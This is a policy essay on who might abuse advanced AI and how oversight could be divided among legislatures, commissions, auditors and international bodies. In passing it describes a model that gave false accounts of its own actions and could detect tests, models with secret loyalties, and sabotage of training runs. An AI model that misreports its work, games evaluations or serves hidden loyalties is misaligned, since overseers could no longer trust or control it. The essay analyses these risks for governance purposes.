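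The paper recommends that developers let outsiders inspect models and training data for secret loyalties, secure models even against company executives, and train models to refuse to help with coups. It also recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure that no one person directs enough of it to overthrow the state.

Refusal is hard to get right because a model would have to judge which orders were unlawful. After a disputed election, both sides might claim to be the legal government, and a model that refused too readily could leave the real one defenceless. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic, an American company that built in such a refusal without the Pentagon's agreement might also risk exclusion. Congress could remove that risk by requiring the refusal by statute.

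There is good historical evidence that rulers have needed many people's cooperation, but it doesn't yet show whether AI will replace those people. Astra can attack a computer network without human guidance, but holding a capital city is a different task, and no country has handed most of its soldiers' and officials' work to machines.

The premise that AI would obey the plotters is also conjecture. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it gave false accounts of its own actions, and a plotter would need a more reliable model. Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that AI that outperformed people at everything would absorb power rather than grant it. If he is right, the leader of an AI-enabled coup might soon lose control to the AI.

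### Presidents and generals

Of the four actors considered here, a head of state is probably the most likely to abuse advanced AI, at least while governments still hold most of the armed force. Heads of state start with the most power because they already command the armed forces and the civil service. They could replace much of both with AI through ordinary purchasing, with a reasonable argument about cost or speed at every step, and might not have to break the law until the replacements were in place. In *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), the political scientist Nancy Bermeo found that open coups had become rarer since the Cold War, and that elected leaders now more often weaken the checks on themselves gradually.

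A president who wanted to abuse control of advanced AI would still need a capable model that followed personal instructions and technicians to install it, and anyone who noticed would have to stay silent. Congress could refuse the money, judges could rule against the president, and officers could refuse to hand over their duties. The supplier could object too, but Trump's order NSPM-11 forbids it to disable a model the armed forces depend on unless it has approval. That rule has a sound purpose, because a company that could shut off a model to stop a rogue president could also shut it off when a president was acting lawfully.

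Generals control weapons directly, but they don't usually control the model or the rules for changing its instructions. They would have to gain control of both and keep other commanders from interfering. Unlike a president, they would be openly breaking the law from the first day. AI would help them most by making them less dependent on their subordinates. A general now needs colonels to pass on an illegal order, but might need only the right password to command an automated brigade. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command could add to the danger if it put many automated weapons under one officer. The other services and the president could resist if their own systems did not take orders from the same source.

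### Company leaders

The head of a frontier developer does not command an army, so the most likely route to power would be to make the armed forces and other agencies dependent on a model secretly loyal to that person. Customers such as the Pentagon can test a model before installing it, but a test is less useful if the model can detect it, as Astra sometimes could. Another route would be to build a model so far ahead of all others that its owner could use it to outwit a government. Nobody has shown that this is possible, though companies do have access to their best models before anyone else.

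Staff are the best check on a company's leaders at present. OpenAI's employees threatened to leave to get Sam Altman back, and staff could make the same threat if a chief executive was planning a crime. But the threat works only while the company needs them, and if AI did most of the research, a handful of executives could carry on without them. Rival companies might notice a hidden loyalty in the company's AI, since they have the skill to look for one and a commercial reason to expose it. The government can also arrest a chief executive or cut the power to a data centre, as long as its police and electricity grid don't depend on that company's AI.

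### A network of funders

A donor with allies in several institutions has neither troops nor an AI model. To seize power, the donor would need allies inside a frontier developer who could secretly alter or take its best model, and others in government who would choose not to intervene. All of them would have to put the donor's network above their employers and keep this secret. That would probably be difficult, since OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman but could not prevent his return, and groups that share a funder have argued publicly over AI policy.

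A network could more easily abuse its influence than seize control. It might persuade a government to put all advanced AI in a single project and then see its allies appointed to run it, without anyone breaking a law. People who believe that humanity's survival is at stake may also excuse methods they would condemn in others, as Cremer and Kemp feared. The people who had to approve the project and its staff could stop this, more easily if they knew who had paid whom. Davidson's paper is some evidence that not everyone close to effective altruism wants such a project. Will MacAskill, a founder of the movement, commented on an earlier Forethought note that advised against one.

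### How a legislature could be bypassed

On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Some members climbed the fence to get in, and the 190 present, out of 300, voted unanimously to end martial law. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him by telephone to break down the doors and drag people out, and that he had not obeyed. Yoon denied giving such an order. He agreed to lift martial law about six hours after declaring it.

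South Korea's National Assembly used its constitutional power to end martial law in December 2024, but its members might not have been able to vote if machines had been guarding the doors. Control of the budget would not have helped much either, because the government would already have owned the machines. The U.S. Congress would therefore have to set conditions before paying for an automated force. It could require approval from outside the president's chain of command before AI-controlled weapons operate inside the country, and require that the units closest to the capital keep human soldiers.

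Legislators would also need to know if someone had changed the weapons' instructions. A committee for military AI, like the one Congress set up for atomic energy in 1946, would need engineers who could inspect the software and its usage records. The engineers would probably also need a capable model from an independent supplier. Otherwise, the committee might have to rely on AI controlled by the executive it was overseeing.

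### The case for a single project

Some people would give one government-led project control over the development of the most advanced AI. In *The Project*, part of his June 2024 manuscript *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that the United States will have such a project by 2027 or 2028. He imagines the main AI laboratories and cloud companies merging their efforts under something like a defence contract, which need not mean nationalisation. Congress would provide the money and some of the oversight.

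His first reason is the risk of theft. He thinks no private company could withstand the full effort of Chinese intelligence, so the researchers would have to work in secure buildings under constant monitoring, and the government would have to guard the data centres. His second reason is that a project combining the country's best researchers and chips would get further ahead of China. It could use part of that lead to solve safety problems, whereas separate companies would find it hard to slow down together.

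Aschenbrenner also worries about company leaders. He argues that if superintelligence will be the most powerful weapon in the world, a company's chief executive should no more command it than the nuclear arsenal. Courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained the American government for centuries, whereas OpenAI's special board failed its first test. Davidson's argument weakens this comparison, because officers can refuse illegal orders only if the government still needs them, and superintelligence might make them unnecessary.

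Aschenbrenner says his main claim is a forecast, and so far it has done poorly on one point. He expected a frightening demonstration, such as AI hacking critical systems on its own, to help push the US government into an AI project. OpenAI's models did something close to that in July 2026, and the administration responded with a voluntary accord and a task force. He could still be right by 2028. Aschenbrenner also predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected early on that this prediction rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

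### Forethought's case against

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes that a single project would be "probably net bad", though its authors are very uncertain. They accept that one project would reduce racing between Western companies and would have fewer systems to protect. But it would be a more attractive target, so China might attack it earlier and harder. The government could instead provide strong security for several companies, or require it of them.

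They are also unsure that a single project would increase the lead over China. Pooling chips should speed up the work, but bureaucracy and the loss of competition might slow it down, and China might respond by centralising too. Even a larger lead might not produce the pause Aschenbrenner wants. If politicians had justified the project as a way to beat China, they would find it awkward to stop it while it was ahead.

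Forethought worries most that a single AI project would gain too much power. Competing companies have the skill to find one another's misconduct and a reason to publicise it. They also have to sell their best models to keep up, so the rest of the world gets access to them. A single project would have no competitors to expose its misconduct or push it to sell its models, and it would work closely with the president. Its founders could write in checks and balances, for example by allowing it only to pretrain and test models, while private companies adapted them and sold access. But Forethought questions what would make the project respect those limits once it had become enormously powerful.

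Nobody has a convincing answer yet about which actor is most likely to abuse control of advanced AI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes seven safeguards for a project under direct US control. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which considers what a national project would need, says that traditional checks and balances were not designed for so much concentrated power.

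The two sides differ partly because they fear different things. The Forethought researchers put the risk of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control below 10%, which is lower than many of their colleagues' estimates. Someone who put it at 50% and believed that only a single project could slow down in time might reasonably accept a higher risk of dictatorship.

### Would rivals allow a monopoly?

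Hendrycks and colleagues, who expect rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance, also oppose a single project. They criticise a proposal for a Manhattan Project to build superintelligence, made by a commission that advises Congress on China. They argue that satellites could easily spot the site, and that a secret project would have to either trust or exclude the many top researchers who are Chinese nationals.

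*Superintelligence Strategy* calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A rival could start by spying, then secretly spoil a training run, for instance by corrupting the data or making chips fail more often. Training is unpredictable enough that the victim might not notice. If that failed, the rival could launch a cyberattack on the data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the building. Burying the data centre would make construction take three to five times as long, and saboteurs could strike before it was finished. The paper argues that because each state would know this, none would dare to bid for dominance.

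The historical evidence for this is mixed. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the Stuxnet virus later damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, but neither country had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear sites in 1969, after China had tested a bomb, but decided against it. Only the United States had the bomb between 1945 and 1949, and the Soviets spied on its programme without attacking it, though they could hardly have reached the factories.

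Deterrence also requires each side to know how close the other is to a breakthrough. A missile launch is easy to recognise, but an AI that is rapidly improving its successors might be running in an ordinary data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could check a rival's code on site and report only whether it broke the rules. This technology is still speculative, and without it a nervous government might bomb a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. The same reasoning applies to a private company that gets far enough ahead, so keeping development out of government hands would reduce the danger but not remove it.

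An international project might reassure rivals if they could join it. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) considers the arguments for and against one. Hendrycks and colleagues note that policymakers have shown less interest in an international project than in a national one.

### The careless developer

If many developers can build a dangerous system, the most careless of them may decide for everybody. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). Suppose a model would be catastrophic, and each developer able to build it has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* developers builds it is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 23% for five developers and 40% for ten.

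Real developers' chances of error would be neither fixed nor independent. Competition could raise each developer's 5% chance of error, while a warning from one company might make the others more careful. If they all relied on the same faulty test, they would tend to make the same mistake, so extra developers would add less risk. A single secretive organisation with no rivals to point out its errors might make more of them, but it would have to be wrong more than 23% of the time to be worse than the five developers in this example.

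A single person can misuse a powerful technology. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins, although most experts in the field thought such experiments irresponsible. Biologists did keep to their 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments, but many more people could misuse a stolen or published AI model than could have run those experiments.

Aguirre wants governments to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, which would avoid the choice between one developer and many. He proposes hard limits on the computing power used to train and run AI, and thinks governments could enforce them because so few companies make the necessary chips. Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary halt would fail because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it, and that a treaty could not be enforced without verification. Aguirre's limits would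 be compulsory, so the disagreement is mainly about whether inspectors could find hidden chips and whether governments would act on what they found.

Forethought suggests that governments could also leave development with several companies but require them to get permission from a central body before training a much more capable model. That body could stop a careless company without owning a model that it might be tempted to misuse. It could still abuse its position by refusing permission to companies disliked by the politicians who control it.

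## How could authority be divided among them?

A central licensing body would be harder to abuse if different people set its limits, applied them, checked its work and could dismiss its head. Four designs divide those jobs differently.

| Design | Who sets limits | Who acts | Who checks | Who can remove the decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute with a standing committee | Congress | An executive agency | The committee and the courts | The president, whom voters can replace |
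| Independent commission | Congress in outline, the commission in detail | The commission | Courts and congressional committees | The president, in principle only for misconduct or neglect |
| Licensed private auditors | Legislature or agency | Auditors test, and the company or an agency decides | The licensing agency | The agency, by withdrawing an auditor's licence |
| International body | Governments, by treaty | Inspectors, with governments enforcing their findings | Member governments | Member governments acting together |

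### A statute and a standing committee

Under the first design, Congress would write the limits into law, a department such as Commerce would enforce them, and a permanent committee would oversee the department, as the joint committee did for atomic energy. This design has the clearest accountability of the four, because officials answer to an elected president.

Congress has no such committee for AI. When Obernolte and Trahan drafted their AI package, a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so they split it into 11 bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. That month, Senator Ben Ray Luján asked for a bipartisan select committee that would bring in technical experts and coordinate the other committees. He did not say in his letter who would sit on it or what it would control,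 according to MeriTalk's *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*.

Senator John Hickenlooper made a similar proposal in November. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee until January, replied that taking AI away from committees like his "makes no sense" (WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*). Lau and colleagues note that Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as leader on 1 December, has not said where he stands. A committee that could only hold hearings would be much weaker than the 1946 committee, which handled every bill on atomic energy.

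It would also need to work in public where it could. In 2023 Schumer held nine closed forums on AI, which gave technology executives unusual access to senators and left no full public record. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) point out that even the 9/11 Commission, which dealt with national security, held public hearings.

### An independent commission

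In September Representative Ro Khanna called for a new federal agency like those for nuclear energy and aeroplanes, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. The president can dismiss the head of the Federal Aviation Administration, which is part of the Department of Transportation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission instead has five members with staggered terms, and by law the president may remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

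That protection is useful for AI because it would make it harder for a president to punish a company he disliked. Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he also asks for safeguards against "political favoritism". But the protection may not hold. In June 2025 Trump fired a nuclear commissioner without giving a reason, and that year the Supreme Court let him keep members of other commissions out of office while they sued.

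If the protection did hold, voters who thought the commission reckless or timid would have to wait for its members' terms to end. Commissioners also have to hear evidence and vote, so they are better suited to a decision that can take a month than to one due the same day.

### Licensed private auditors

On 9 September Governor Newsom signed two California laws on AI auditors. AB 1405 creates a state registry of auditors and sets standards for their independence (CIO Dive). SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations" and on what grounds they can lose that status. The law lists conflicts of interest, false statements and poor cybersecurity among the grounds to consider (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Designated auditors must report each year to the agency and the legislature on their methods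 and changes in their funding.

No company has to hire an auditor. A company might still choose to because a court can consider the audit if someone sues over harm from the company's AI, though the audit does not settle the case. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants audits to be compulsory for all frontier developers.

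Legislators also narrowed SB 813 before passing it. An earlier version, which a California State Assembly committee analysed, would have set up a separate AI safety commission and covered audits against an "advanced safety standard". The final law covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Because SB 53 sets no limit on risk, an auditor might confirm that a company followed its published safety plan without judging whether the plan was good enough.

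SB 813 lets the company pay its auditor, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result, but an auditor that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013, some factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors as usual. Others were randomly assigned auditors paid from a central fund, and inspectors rechecked some of the readings. The assigned auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut pollution. AI audits are harder to recheck than smokestack readings, but a state could copy the method of assigning and paying auditors.

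The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to undergo outside review and let the federal government revoke a verifier's licence. Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that developed this model, expects competition between verifiers to improve their methods. That is plausible if verifiers compete on accuracy, but they may compete on leniency instead if developers can choose who reviews them.

Even honest auditors have poor tools for testing AI models. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR, for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that it is very difficult to know whether we can learn much from test results about what happens outside the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that results become less reliable as testers move from single models to groups of agents. Regulators would therefore do better to use an audit as evidence for their decision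 than to treat a pass as final.

### Evaluators inside the companies

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's. The evaluators would report incidents, examine training as well as finished models, and check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments. Amodei committed Anthropic to this and compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

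Bank supervisors, however, are public officials with a legal right of access, and their agency can order a bank to change. Anthropic chooses its own evaluators, who have no power over it. Amodei evidently sees that voluntary access is not enough, because *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* makes embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation. The others are risk assessments, testing and audits, limits on AI's ability to speed up its own development, and slower progress at the frontier.

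By mid-October six METR employees had Anthropic hardware, office space and access similar to that of the company's own risk teams, though they cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Other evaluators have less freedom; SecureBio, which studies biological risks, needs approval to publish. Anthropic is also paying for an evaluation by Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators has published an open letter against such ties (Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*).

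Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including METR, but thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. One team has four months and another has six weeks, the teams cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Thezvi still thinks the work is valuable, and OpenAI allowed it voluntarily.

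Embedded evaluators could give any of the four designs the inside knowledge that governments lack. To do this, they would need a statute that gives them a legal right of access, has a public body choose and pay them, and requires them to report serious problems to someone who can issue an order. Public selection would also settle some of the doubts about METR's independence.

### An international body

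A national regulator cannot stop a developer in another country. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes that governments jointly build an "Off Switch", the laws and monitoring they would need to halt dangerous AI development everywhere. The team hopes governments will eventually use it, but concedes that the plan would be hard to carry out and would delay AI's benefits. It also rates the plan's risk of locking in a bad regime as medium, which is fair, since a body able to stop AI worldwide would be extremely powerful.

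Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, thinks governments could enforce a ban on superintelligence. Writing in Persuasion, he points out that one Taiwanese company makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, using machines from a single Dutch firm, and that satellites can see large data centres. Countries that joined a ban could use sanctions and export controls against those that didn't. But he expects enforcement to get harder within a few years, as developers learn to do more with less hardware.

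The International Atomic Energy Agency is the obvious model for an international AI agency. Its inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, and its board can report violations to the UN Security Council. The United States and China can each veto action there, so a similar AI agency could hardly restrain the two leading AI powers against their will. Voters would also have the least influence over this kind of body, because they could at most replace their own government's delegate.

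The United States and China have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but neither seems ready for more. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to curb China's AI. An international body could begin by sharing incident reports and test methods, then take on inspections if governments came to trust it.

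### Citizens' assemblies

Inspectors and auditors can measure a danger, but somebody still has to decide how much of it people should accept. A citizens' assembly, a group chosen by lot to resemble the population, is one way to find out what the public thinks. Its members hear experts and campaigners, discuss the question for several weekends and make recommendations. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion, and the following year 66% of voters in a referendum chose to remove the constitutional ban. Cambridge's review board did similar work in 1976, but the city manager picked its members.

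An assembly on AI could say what chance of disaster would be tolerable in exchange for faster medical research, or which military uses should be off limits however reliable the technology is. Pollsters can ask such questions too, but most respondents answer without having heard the arguments. The assembly should not have to decide whether a particular model is dangerous.

Whoever chooses the speakers at a citizens' assembly can steer the result. This is a particular problem for AI because so many experts work for AI companies or receive grants from effective-altruist funders. The organisers would have to invite both groups and say who pays them. Voters cannot remove an assembly's members, so it should advise and leave the decision to the legislature. Politicians may then ignore the advice. President Macron promised to pass on a French climate assembly's proposals "without filter", but his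 government weakened or dropped many of them. A statute could at least require Congress to vote on an assembly's main recommendations.

### A model that can break into classified networks

Miotti quotes General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA, as confirming that Anthropic's Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Suppose a developer discovers the same ability in a new, unreleased model, and Congress has already passed a law combining several of the designs above. That law could divide the decisions as follows.

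| Due within | Decision | Who decides | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A day | Suspend release and risky internal use | The company at once, then the Commerce Secretary by order | Embedded evaluators and the standing committee |
| A day | Disconnect or repair exposed networks | The Pentagon and intelligence agencies | The president and the standing committee |
| A month | Extend, relax or lift the suspension, and choose which defenders may use the model | An independent commission | The courts and the standing committee |
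| A year | Set rules for all models with this ability | Congress | The courts and voters |
| A year | Seek an agreement with other countries | The president | The Senate, if there is a treaty |

On the first day speed matters most, and a mistake is easy to reverse because nobody outside the company depends on the model yet. The company can act first because it has the model. The secretary's order then prevents the company from reversing its decision, and evaluators in the building can confirm that no copies are still running. The company should store the model securely rather than delete it, because defenders may need it to find the flaws it exploited.

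The Pentagon should decide what happens to its own networks, because it knows which of them a war plan depends on. But it should not decide what happens to the model, because it might want the model as a weapon, which would give it a reason to keep the flaws secret and the model available.

Within a month, outside evaluators can repeat the company's tests and the NSA can report on the damage the model could do. The commission can also hear the company's side, which nobody did in public before the government restricted Fable 5. If the company shows that rival models have the same ability, the commission would have to restrict them too or explain why only one company should be restricted. The commission is better placed than the secretary to decide this because its members would not have to defend their own order.

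The rules due within a year would bind every developer and involve choices that technical knowledge cannot settle, such as whether private companies may own such models and whether the armed forces may use them against other countries. Congress has the strongest claim to make those choices, and a year is long enough for a citizens' assembly to report before Congress decides. Congress would also have to pay for safer networks.

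Effective-altruist funders have no decision to make in this case. They could pay for better tests, or for researchers who think the commission is wrong, as long as they disclose the funding. Since nobody can dismiss them, they should not choose the evaluators.

### What another veto costs

The plan above lets the secretary issue the first day's order without anyone's consent. Requiring approval from the commission and the committee could make the order harder to issue, even though it might seem safer. The political scientist George Tsebelis explained in *Veto Players* (2002) that the status quo becomes harder to change as more actors have to agree and as their preferences grow further apart.

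The figures below are invented for illustration. Each veto holder independently blocks 60% of bad actions and 20% of good ones. With *n* veto holders, 0.4ⁿ of bad actions and 0.8ⁿ of good ones get through.

| Veto holders | Bad actions let through | Good actions let through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 80% |
| 2 | 16% | 64% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 51.2% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 32.8% |

If each veto holder stops 60% of the bad actions that reach them and 20% of the good ones, three veto holders stop nearly all the bad actions but also almost half of the good ones. The right number depends on the stakes. Suppose good and bad actions are proposed equally often, and a bad one does *L* times as much harm as a good one brings benefit. Adding a veto holder to *n* existing ones is then worthwhile as long as 2ⁿ is less than 3*L*, so the best number is two if *L* is 1 and five if *L* is 10.

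Because nobody can take back a model's weights once they are released, there is a case for letting several bodies veto a release. That case doesn't extend to a short suspension, which can be lifted, so no body should have a veto over one. If the veto holders disagree, the outcome depends on who needs their approval. A deadlock keeps the model off the market if the company needs a licence, but lets the company carry on if the government needs approval to intervene.

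The calculation is too favourable if the veto holders are not independent. If all three always reached the same verdict, they would let through 40% of bad actions, the same as a single veto holder. If they shared a verdict half of the time and judged independently otherwise, they would let through 23.2% of bad actions and 65.6% of good ones.

A commission, a committee and an auditor who all rely on the same company's test report can all miss what the company missed, even if they are honest. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI and a model from the same family as the attacking models, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article that Senator McNerney's office reposted. A blind spot shared by those models could have affected both the attack and the inquiry.

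Shared funding has a similar effect, because two evaluators who depend on the same donor or developer may both hesitate to offend it. Party loyalty may also lead a committee run by the president's party to approve whatever he does, or one run by his opponents to block good and bad actions alike. Congress could reduce these influences by paying evaluators from different budgets, requiring at least one to run its own tests, and dividing committee seats equally between the parties.

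### Powers that expire

An official who can act without permission should need permission to continue. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations at once. These lapse seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament unless both houses approve them, and after 30 days even if approved. Ministers can then make new regulations, which also need approval.

American law mostly works the other way round. A president can renew a national emergency every year, and Congress has to pass a law to end it. In 2019 both houses voted to end Trump's emergency on the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override the veto. The emergency President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than four decades later.

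For AI, the secretary's suspension could lapse after 30 days unless the commission confirmed it, and after six months unless Congress approved it. A president who wanted to keep the suspension would then need a majority in Congress, rather than just enough votes to sustain a veto. Congress would need to guarantee a vote by a fixed date and exempt it from the filibuster. Otherwise, 41 senators could block the vote and let the suspension of a dangerous model lapse. The law should also forbid the secretary from reissuing the order on the same evidence.

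Expiry dates on ordinary AI laws need more care, because they strengthen whoever gains when the law lapses. If Congress let the three-year override of state laws in the Obernolte-Trahan draft expire, the states would get their powers back. But if the duty to report incidents had an expiry date, companies would only have to delay its renewal to be free of it. It would be safer to put expiry dates on technical details, such as how much computing power brings a model under the law, and to leave the reporting duty in force until Congress repeals it.
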